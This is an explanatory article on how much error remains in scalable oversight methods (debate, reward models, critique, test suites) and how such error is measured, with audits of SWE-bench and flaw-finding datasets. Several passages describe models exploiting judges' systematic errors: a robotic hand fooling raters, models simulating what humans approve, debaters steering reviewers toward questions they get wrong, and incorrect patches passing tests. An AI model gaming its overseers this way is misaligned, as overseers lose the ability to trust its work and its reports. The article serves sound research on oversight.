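# Errors that remain after scalable oversight, and whether an adversary can exploit them

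## What oversight error is and why its pattern matters

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisors could not do, or could not properly check, without help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task calls for. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code and is trained on grades from people who cannot tell from reading it whether the code will work.

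*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons why people judge such work badly. Some people lack time or care, and some cannot see enough. In one case, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object using people's ratings of flat images of its attempts, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object so that it appeared to be reaching for it. On the hardest work, people make mistakes even with full information and plenty of time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for a good result and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment implies about the safety of a future model.

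Oversight methods are meant to improve on the unaided grader, and each ends in a verdict. The judge is whatever gives that verdict, whether a person, a model, a program such as a test suite, or some combination. The overseen model is the AI system whose work the judge assesses. The residual error is the share of verdicts that are still wrong even with the method in use.

### Oversight with and without people

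Developers use AI either to assist human judges or to replace them, a distinction that *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) makes in passing. Oversight is human-free if no person takes part in the individual verdict, as when a test suite passes or fails a program. It is human-assisted if a person does take part, usually with AI help, as when a reviewer reads an AI's list of suspected bugs and then decides.

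The two shade into each other. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that a developer who moved entirely to AI raters might still need people to supply training data for the raters, to evaluate them and to write the rules they apply. A human misconception can therefore survive inside a verdict that no human touched. One system can also contain both kinds of oversight. In their own study of fact-checking, Jain and colleagues let an AI rater decide every sentence on which its confidence exceeded a threshold, and gave people the remaining 280 of 1,918. (They prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest judging a very large number of outputs.)

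Seven methods recur in the literature. One is AI feedback under written principles, which Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI. A model assesses outputs against rules that people wrote, and its assessments replace human ones in training. Another is reward modelling, in which a network called a reward model learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. Developers then train the overseen model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out this approach as a general research programme.

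The next three methods give the judge, human or machine, something to read before deciding. In critique, a model points out flaws in an output, so the judge has to confirm a mistake, which is often easier than finding it. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues to the judge for a single answer, which may be wrong, and nobody argues the other side. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate. In debate, two strong models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments in front of the judge. Debate works only if true arguments have a steady advantage in persuading that judge.

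In recursive reward modelling, the models from one stage help to evaluate and train those of the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the hope that successively more capable reward models can train increasingly powerful systems. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels without anyone correcting their errors, and its developers hope that it will outperform the weaker model. In a well-known experiment, GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) observes that the strong model avoids some of the weaker model's errors but not all of them.

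### The proxy signal and the true one

In 2025, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* offered a notation that fits all of these methods. R is the proxy signal used in training, such as whether human annotators think an answer is correct. R* is the true signal, which in this example is whether the answer is correct. Nobody can look up R* directly for tasks that need scalable oversight.

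Suppose both signals are 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for an unacceptable one. Then R − R* is 0 when the judge is right, +1 when it approves a wrong or harmful output (a false acceptance), and −1 when it rejects a correct or harmless one (a false rejection). For example, a checker that compares text character by character commits a false rejection if it refuses "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) associates false rejection mainly with rule-based checkers like this one, and false acceptance with language models that credit incorrect solutions.

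What counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted R* to be. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, gives the example of a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps. Approving it is a false acceptance if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not an error if the designer cares only about the answer.

Anthropic grants that the gap between R and R* may sometimes not matter for training, but it worries about a model sophisticated enough to predict R − R*, and so to predict where its judge goes wrong. It compares such a model to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns to give the answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. Harris and colleagues recall an older version of this worry, which contrasts a "direct translator", a model that reports what it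 internally represents as true, with a "human simulator", a model that reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two behave identically when the judge is right, but training on R favours the simulator when the judge is wrong.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A random error varies between repeated or independent judgements of the same item, so more judgements average it out. If a judge errs on 5% of occasions, independently each time, a majority of three verdicts errs on about 0.7% and a majority of five on about 0.1%. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of item. If judges share a misconception, the majority will be wrong however many judges there are. The same is true of copies of one AI model, or of different models with much the same training data. The AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that a protocol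 can correct for noise in its human judges by sampling their answers often enough, but has to ask them different questions where they are systematically wrong.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic error from the perspective of training. An error is random if, given whether the answer is truly correct, nothing else about the question or answer affects the chance of a wrong verdict. It is systematic if that chance depends on content, such as a keyword or how close the answer is to the right number. The two definitions mostly agree, but they can differ when a judge always gives the same wrong verdict on one odd item, with no wider pattern. Asking again will not help, yet the overseen model can learn little from the error that carries over to other questions. Under the content-based definition, random error rates stay constant during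 training, whereas systematic error rates can change because the model can learn to trigger or avoid those errors.

Harris and colleagues explain why a model might learn a systematic error instead of ignoring it, starting from evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions first. Scattered mistakes in the feedback have no simple description, so a model that already understands the task well may ignore them and learn what its trainers intended. But a systematic error can follow a short rule, such as "agree with the user", and training tends to favor that rule if agreeing raises the score across a large share of the training data.

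A systematic error is exploitable only if it is a false acceptance that the overseen model, or whatever optimises it, can learn to find and produce at will. A systematic false rejection withholds credit from good work, and the usual response is to phrase the work differently. If a false acceptance depends on something outside the model's control, such as a wrong entry in the answer key for one question, the model can't reproduce it elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi add that the model must be able to produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. A flaw that a weak model never triggers can therefore be harmless with that model but exploitable by its successor.

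An adversary here is anything that pushes outputs towards the judge's errors, whether or not it has intentions. The most common is the training process itself. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the model has no hidden aim. A second kind is a model that deliberately seeks out the errors, for instance to sabotage the rating of its own work in pursuit of a covert objective. The third kind is outside parties, including users who design inputs to get past a safeguard and, as Casper and colleagues note, malicious annotators who plant bad examples in the feedback data.

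### Two judges with the same 5% error

Suppose two judges each accept 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. On a test of 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, each makes 50 false rejections and 50 false acceptances, a residual error of 5%. The first judge's errors are random. The second judge also rejects correct answers at random, but its false acceptances have a pattern. It accepts every wrong answer of one recognisable type, which makes up 5% of the wrong answers in the test, and rejects all other wrong answers.

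| What the overseen model produces | Chance of approval, random false acceptances | Chance of approval, patterned false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 95% | 95% |
| A wrong answer of the recognisable type | 5% | 100% |
| Any other wrong answer | 5% | 0% |

Under the first judge, the expected reward for an answer is 0.05 + 0.90 × R*, which is 0.95 if the answer is correct and 0.05 if it is wrong, so correct answers always have the higher expected reward. Common training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the average. The constant 0.05 cancels out in this comparison, leaving the true signal at nine tenths of its strength. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in an idealised model of training, the outcome depends on the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones,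 here 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the difference is positive, wrong answers die out and noise only slows the process; if it is zero, the model learns nothing; and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. In this idealised model, even a judge that accepted 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would be good enough, given enough time. That is somewhat too optimistic for practice, since Gupta and Joshi report that random errors also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty holds the model close to its starting point.

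The second judge also scores 0.90 on the test, but the score is no guide here because the calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be approved. This judge approves 100% of wrong answers of the recognisable type and 95% of correct answers. Suppose a model starts out with 60% of its answers correct, 2% wrong in the recognisable way and 38% wrong in other ways. The judge approves 59% of its output and errs on 5%. If training shifts the model until half of its answers are correct and half are of the recognisable type, approval rises to 97.5% and the residual error to 52.5%. If training continues until every answer is of that type, the judge approves all of them even though they are all wrong, and anyone who watched only the approval rate would have seen steady improvement.

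Training might not go that far, because five percentage points is a modest advantage and training cannot amplify a type of answer that the model never produces by chance. But the pull toward the favoured type can also be much stronger than the table suggests. The table compares that type with a correct answer, which the model cannot always produce on difficult work. A model that gets 40% of its answers right wins approval for about 41% of honest attempts (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05), so it would win approval more often with a type of wrong answer that passes only half the time. Accepting every correct answer would not be enough to fix this, because the favoured type would still be approved as often as correct answers and may well be easier to produce. Egashira and colleagues also observed a rise in error in one controlled run, where the checker accepted near misses and the false acceptance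 rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50.

The 5% figure was accurate for the test answers, but training then changed the answers. The same problem affects formal guarantees, which usually rest on an error bound ε, the largest share of wrong verdicts that an argument or protocol allows. The AISI post on systematic human error assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, then raises the issue of which questions to count. People might easily meet the bound on the questions they normally receive. But trained debaters could steer the argument towards strange questions that almost never come up in ordinary life, and nearly all of these could be among the small fraction that people get wrong.

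## How to measure the error that remains

To measure a judge's residual error, researchers need tasks whose true answers they can learn in a way that the judge can't. But people want scalable oversight for tasks where nobody has such a way. Researchers therefore usually pick a task that experts can do, use people or models who can't do it alone as the judge, and measure how much closer an oversight method brings the judge's accuracy to the experts'.

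### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed this design in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", and Bowman and colleagues first tried it in 2022. The overseen model's ability falls between that of non-experts, who understand the task but lack the skill or knowledge to do it reliably, and that of experts, who can do it reliably. The non-experts use an oversight method to try to get good work from the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

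If the experts find failures, the researchers revise the method and repeat the test. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could grade the results on a task beyond any expert's ability.

The 2022 experiment was a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests replaced the experts. One test, MMLU, consists mostly of specialised exam questions. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

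Two choices in the study would matter to anyone copying its design. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. Overseers of a task whose answers can't be checked would never get that feedback. The researchers also dropped one of the five participants from each of the two tests because that person did better unaided than the model did (on the exam questions, the dropped participant scored 84% and the other four averaged 57%). Sandwiching requires a model that outperforms unaided participants, but dropping those who beat it made it harder to notice people whom AI assistance fails to help.

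An easier way to handicap a judge is to have it answer questions about a story that only its AI advisers can read and quote. The answer key is trustworthy because anyone who reads the story can check it, and almost any competent adult or model can serve as the judge. But this handicap is unusually easy to overcome. The judge lacks a fact rather than a skill, so one genuine quotation may settle the question. Someone judging a long proof can see every line and still be unable to tell whether the proof is valid, so a method that works by supplying quotations may help them much less.

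The 2022 experiment provides slight evidence of this, because the five-minute limit partly hid the story from participants. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story. AI help raised the accuracy of their pooled answers by 36 percentage points when they could make this check, and by 12 points on the exam questions, where they had no text to search. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hiding a text could also make a method look worse than it is, for instance if the judge cannot see the sentence that follows a misleading quotation.

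### Solutions with marked flaws

Much oversight involves judging a whole piece of reasoning. To test this, researchers need flawed solutions in which someone has already located the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five such datasets, one of which (CELS) has three parts.

| Dataset | What the judge reads | Usable items | Best model at naming the flaw | Expert baseline |
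|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written answers to medical exam questions | 222 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to graduate-level science questions, with flaws written by experts | 382 | 69% | 79%* |
| Modified TheoremQA | Model-written solutions to questions that require a theorem | 190 | 87% | 91%* |
| Python650 | Arguments for or against the correctness of a program | 1,266 | 77% | 60% |
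| CELS Law | Model-written answers on US contract and evidence law | 40 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Lojban | Model-written answers about Lojban, a constructed language | 120 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS Surgery | Model-written answers to surgery questions | 212 | 82% | 85% |

*Not a human score: the AI model o3 compared the flawed solution with a correct one.

The annotations differ between datasets. For the science and theorem questions, they identify the step where the first error occurs. For the medical exam questions, clinicians described what was wrong in their own words, and in CELS, experts marked every sentence as correct or flawed. Recchia and colleagues left out sentences on which the annotators reached no majority. They also asked experts whether each item was unambiguous enough to use, and as a result dropped 97 of 319 medical items and 72 of 192 Lojban items.

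They then asked models to decide whether a solution was correct or flawed, and to name the flaw. A Claude model judged whether each description of a flaw matched the expert's. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at naming the flaw. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model named the flaw in 40% of these, compared with an expert baseline of 26%. Because experts agreed so rarely, some of the models' apparent misses may involve flaws that reasonable people would describe differently.

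The medical baseline comes from a single clinician, whose descriptions of the flaws matched a reference drawn from several clinicians only about a third of the time. If that one clinician had written the answer key, it would have been very different, which suggests that reference answers in general can depend on who writes them.

The scores also make sandwiching harder to use, because it needs an overseen model that is weaker than the experts. Recchia and colleagues found that the best models, which date from 2025, were level with or above their expert baselines on most of the datasets. One response is to use a weak AI model as the non-expert, which keeps the design but measures oversight without humans. Another is to look for tasks where ordinary users are still far behind. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) does this with software, for users who can't fully specify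 what they want or check what they get. It uses expert evaluation to score how closely the result matches the user's intent.

### Planted and naturally occurring errors

A researcher who plants errors knows where they are and can plant as many as needed, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud (2026) tested this in *RTLReviewBench*. Twelve AI models each reviewed code for 42 computer chip designs in two versions, one with a real bug left by a code-writing model and the other with an artificial bug made by changing a single operator or value. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to find because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas an artificial bug is one visibly odd symbol.

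The gap was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a score meant to hold back doubtful answers from a system that turns plain questions into database queries. The checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but the score held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the system itself had produced. Even the figures for planted errors overstate how well the checks detect errors, because the score also held back between a third and two fifths of the same answers before anyone had planted an error in them.

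That last comparison was possible only because the experiment included unaltered controls, which some experiments lack. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten research papers. The paper acknowledges that the test did not measure false alarms and that it is not known how far the results apply to errors researchers make themselves. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a better design, giving the AI reviewers one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies. Each altered copy contains only four errors, on the assumption that a typical real paper has few, and the errors come in three grades from subtle to blatant.

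Collections of natural errors are also biased, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. Errors that fooled the experts are still labeled correct, so a judge that approves them is scored as right. This bias matters less for computer code, where running the code can reveal failures that no reader spotted, than for medicine or law.

An overseen model trained against the judge may produce errors unlike either of these kinds. Recchia and colleagues note this limitation in their own datasets. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that developers should measure a checker on the outputs of the model being trained, which means repeating the measurement as the model changes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a harder test for research work, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, also helped by AI, tries to catch them.

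### Baselines and separate error rates

An oversight method's score means little without the scores of the judge working alone and the AI working alone for comparison. If the assisted judge does no better than the unaided one, the method adds nothing. The person adds nothing if the assisted judge does no better than the AI, because copying the AI's answers would score at least as well.

The AI baseline also has to be a serious attempt. Bowman and colleagues' model scored 57% when asked the exam questions directly, and 66% when they sampled 20 lines of reasoning, kept the best-rated one and added a few worked examples. The assisted participants averaged 75%, so the human appears to add about 18 points over the first baseline and about 10 over the second.

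Researchers should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because very different mixtures of the two can produce the same accuracy. In Mahmud's main test, with 114 correct and 114 faulty chip designs, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar accuracies of 70% and 66%. But GPT-4.1 accepted 2% of the faulty designs and Llama accepted 26%, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone worried about bugs reaching production. Both models would be unacceptable to someone worried about wasted engineering time, since GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct designs and Llama rejected 41%.

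The F1 score, a common summary, has the same weakness. With correct solutions as the target, it is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of approved solutions that are correct, and the share of correct solutions that are approved. The best F1 on the science questions in *FindTheFlaws* was 0.80, with equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions. A judge would get that score if it rejected 20% of the correct solutions and approved 20% of the flawed ones, if it approved every correct solution and half of the flawed ones, or if it approved no flawed solutions but rejected a third of the correct ones. These differences matter a lot to a developer who is about to train a model against the judge.

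A judge can also achieve a low false acceptance rate without detecting errors, simply by rejecting every answer. This is one reason to ask for the flaw as well as the verdict. Llama labelled 74% of the faulty chip designs as faulty, but it identified the actual defect in only 41%.

If the AI advises the judge, for example by recommending an answer, the judge's accuracy should be measured separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of questions. A judge who always follows its advice is also right on 90%, but provides no oversight because they accept every mistake the AI makes. Another judge could have the same overall accuracy and catch most of the AI's mistakes, by being right on 92% of the questions where the AI is right and 72% of those where it is wrong (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.9).

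Separate rates can also be used to calculate what share of approved answers will be wrong when the overseen model gets worse or the work gets harder. If a judge approves 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, its residual error is 5% however often the model is right. But when the model is right 90% of the time, about 0.6% of the answers the judge approves are wrong, and when the model is right 40% of the time, 7.3% are.

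### How many items a test needs

Suppose a judge sees 300 wrong answers and rejects them all. If its false acceptance rate were actually 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n trials without an error, the exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the judge makes one error, the same 1% bound requires about 470 trials instead of about 300.

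A judge must reject about 3,000 wrong answers in a row to show that it accepts fewer than 0.1% of them, and about 30,000 to show that it accepts fewer than 0.01%. A test with 300 wrong answers cannot reliably distinguish a perfect judge from one that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, because the second judge would still have a 74% chance of making no errors.

These are numbers of wrong answers, since the judge cannot falsely accept a correct one. If the overseen model is wrong on 10% of tasks, getting 3,000 wrong answers requires about 30,000 outputs, each with a reference answer. Paying clinicians by the hour to produce those reference answers would be prohibitively expensive, which explains much of the appeal of planted errors.

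Published tests are usually far smaller. One of Mahmud's reviewers, Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed none of 114 bugs, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.6%. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four of the same 114, but this difference could be due to chance. If two equally good models differed on four bugs, the same model would miss all four one time in eight.

Items that share a source carry less information than the same number of independent items. The surgery part of CELS has 2,282 usable sentences, but they come from 212 solutions to about 53 questions, with four solutions per question. If verdicts on sentences from the same question have a correlation of only 0.1, those 2,282 sentences carry about as much information as 440 independent ones. Recchia and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole clusters when they compute their error margins. Asking the same judge about the same item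 again does not enlarge the sample.

The 3/n bound applies only to wrong answers drawn at random from the same source as the test, and no formula removes this limit. Suppose a judge always accepts an odd type of answer that makes up one in 10,000 wrong answers. A sample of 300 wrong answers will miss that type 97% of the time. The researcher would correctly report a rate below 1%, and training could then make the odd type common.

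### Faulty reference answers

All of this assumes that the reference answers are right. If 10% of them are wrong, a perfect judge disagrees with the key on 10% of items and appears to have a 10% error rate. More generally, for verdicts with two options,

apparent error = e + η − 2b

where e is the judge's true error rate, η (eta) is the share of wrong reference answers and b is the share of items on which both are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, b is e × η, and a judge with a true error rate of 5% appears to have one of 14%. A researcher who knows η can then recover the true figure as (0.14 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.05.

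But assuming independence is optimistic. If the judge shares the misconceptions of whoever wrote the key, b is large and the judge looks too good. In the extreme case, a judge that is wrong on 10% of items appears perfect because the key is wrong on exactly the same items. This is a real possibility when people wrote the key and the judge learned from people's ratings.

When wrong answers are rare, the distortion is worse for the false acceptance rate, which is usually the rate that matters most. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and 100 are wrong, a key that mislabels 10% of each group marks 180 answers as wrong, but 90 of these are correct. A perfect judge approves those 90, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 50%, while its false rejection rate appears to be about 1%.

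Mahmud ran into this problem with a set of 120 pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. He later found that in six pairs the "faulty" design did the same thing as the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses by the twelve reviewers. Removing them lowered the pooled miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. Three of the six pairs had also made the reviewers seem blind to bugs from one code generator.

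Rechecking the items on which the judge disagrees with the answer key finds bad labels. In Mahmud's test, all twelve reviewers rejected one supposedly correct design, and the cause was a mismatch between the design's specification and the reference. But rechecking only the disagreements removes the label errors that count against the judge and keeps those that count in its favour. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well gives an estimate of how many label errors remain among them.

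### When there is no reference answer

The tasks that motivate scalable oversight may have no answer key to correct. Researchers can still test whether judges are consistent, whether they agree with each other and whether irrelevant changes affect their judgments. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes such a screening for an AI dental hygiene coach. The paper acknowledges that the screening cannot establish whether any of the judges is correct and describes a plan to have an expert check, though the expert could also be wrong.

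The same difficulty came up in an exchange about the error bound ε. Geoffrey Irving of AISI, who co-invented AI debate and wrote the post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, wants experiments to be able to verify that people's errors stay within the bound on a given distribution of questions, μ. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked in a comment how that could work, pointing out that for many of the questions people would have to answer, there is no source of true answers to compare theirs with.

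Irving offered two options. In some cases, more resources produce more accurate answers, for example from a team with greater expertise and more time. If researchers also know μ, which he said is hard, comparing these answers with ordinary ones gives "some purchase on ε". The other option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task developers care about, and then lower it a little. A debate protocol with a larger ε tolerates more human mistakes, but fewer true claims can survive in it. Irving said that this second option "isn't amazing".

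The expensive team is an improvement, and for many questions it is probably the best anyone can do. But comparing judges with the team only measures how often they disagree, so the formula for faulty reference answers applies again. Suppose ordinary judges are wrong on 8% of questions and the team is wrong on 3%, all of which the ordinary judges also get wrong. The two disagree on 5%, so a researcher who treats the team's answers as correct sets ε at 5% when it should be 8%. The missing 3% are mistakes that people still make when they have expertise and time, and a well-trained debater could rely on those mistakes most safely.

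As for μ, Irving notes that developers can always see which questions trained debaters actually put to people, so a team could regrade a sample of those. However, these questions exist only after training, and further training can change them. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that people err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their errors in a predictable direction. An ε measured on rested volunteers in a quiet study may not hold for reviewers whom a debater is trying to mislead.

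Choosing ε by how much error the protocol can tolerate has a simpler problem, which is that it doesn't measure human error. If people are wrong on 4% of questions and the protocol becomes useless above 2%, the developers will choose a value below 2%, the system will run smoothly, and they won't learn from the procedure that their assumption is false. At best they learn how much error they could tolerate.

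Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes for the missing answers. One is sandwiching, which uses tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot. The other is research completed after the overseen model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the outcome but the model does not. Both give real error rates on work that calls for judgement. However, completed research is not a representative sample, because it leaves out the questions that nobody managed to settle.

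Researchers would still have to extrapolate the measured rate from the substitute task to the real one, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that nobody can directly measure how well it carries over without a way to evaluate the real task. In most fields, later experiments eventually expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for judgements about whether an advanced AI system is safe, because developers may have deployed the system before anyone discovers that the judgement was wrong.

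## How much error remains when AI systems or programs judge alone

Oversight without humans is the easiest kind to measure, because researchers can run a program or model over thousands of answers without paying anyone to read them. Nearly all the results concern tasks with known answers, such as mathematics and code, so they probably understate the error on work that nobody knows how to check.

Programs tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and models by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared the two on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the program would be wrong about 5% of the time and the model about 25%.

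One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

### Programs that compare answers or run code

When a program that compares final answers makes a mistake, it is usually because a correct answer came in a form its author didn't expect. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics on average, and 42% to 65% in general science. In an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Error rates also depend heavily on a checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same list of rewritten correct answers, and two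 configurations of a single software library disagreed on half of the list. Readers therefore can't infer much about a checker's error rate from its name alone.

These checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. One of them accepted any number that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or larger. This error would hardly affect its score on an ordinary test, but it is perfectly predictable.

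Programs that test code have the opposite weakness, because they run the code on a limited number of inputs and accept faulty code that works on all of them. When researchers gave HumanEval, a popular set of coding problems, 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of models fell by up to 19% to 29%. But longer test suites can also reject correct code. The original tests for MBPP, another set of coding problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected, and only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection.

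Formal proof checkers come closest to a judge without errors. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and Lean can't detect a bad translation. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal proof benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

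### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. The change is then graded by running tests written for the original human fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate problem and removing the ones with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

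OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports many flaws that that review had missed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138, was a narrow test, which requires an implementation detail that the problem description doesn't mention. For example, one problem asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

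Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the description leaves out. In one case, the original human fix corrected three faults in a mathematical function and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but still failed the tests. Both kinds of test produce false rejections if the designer wants code that does what the description asks for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

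OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so they are not a random sample of the 500. Tests that reject correct solutions cause such failures, so false rejections are overrepresented in the audit. A test that accepts faulty code makes a problem look easy, which would have kept the problem out of the audit. The 59.4% figure therefore can't be applied to the whole benchmark, and it is almost no evidence about false acceptances.

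The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and this is a minimum because 362 problems went unaudited. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84% if the tests for all 82 rejected their work. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so faulty tests could have caused most of its failures.

Some models had an advantage over that programmer because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter remembered from the project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the problem description didn't specify it. It may be right to approve such code, but the approval is a misleading measure of the model's ability.

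Gupta and Joshi describe the best evidence on false acceptances, an experiment in which an attacker got a known-incorrect change past the tests on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified problems at the first attempt, and on more with repeated attempts. The same test suites can reject working code over irrelevant details and accept code that doesn't work.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% comes from these two figures. This sample is much better than the first one because the filter covered every task, though it could still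 have missed flaws in the 445 it didn't flag.

The second audit also found false acceptances. Overly strict tests cause false rejections, as do descriptions that omit requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests cause false acceptances, because they don't check the whole requested feature and so let incomplete work pass. The human engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, and it is worrying because it suggests that AI reviewers are worse than humans at noticing when a test is too easy.

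A flawed test does not always give a wrong verdict, so neither 59.4% nor 30% is a residual error. A test that requires a particular function name still correctly rejects code that doesn't work. Models can also often pass broken tasks, as the scores on SWE-bench Pro show. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. Only 482 tasks were sound by the engineers' count, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Low coverage could explain about 69 of these. In the rest, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required.

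### Reward models and model judges

In most tests of model judges, the judge chooses the best of several answers. Each mistake therefore both rejects the good answer and accepts a bad one, so these tests can't show whether a judge is more prone to false acceptances or false rejections.

Three such benchmarks were hard for the models of early 2025. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025) has 1,865 questions in six categories, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers and emphasises factual and logical correctness, while RM-Bench tests whether a judge can recognise the better answer despite distracting differences in length, formatting and style (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). The 2025 scores below for JudgeBench and RM-Bench come from the reward models that *HelpSteer3-Preference* introduced in May 2025, which beat the previous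 best scores of 64.3% and 70.1%. The 2026 scores come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which presents a system for turning a general-purpose model into a judge.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | High score, 2025 | High score, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 84.1% | 85.0% (Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B) |
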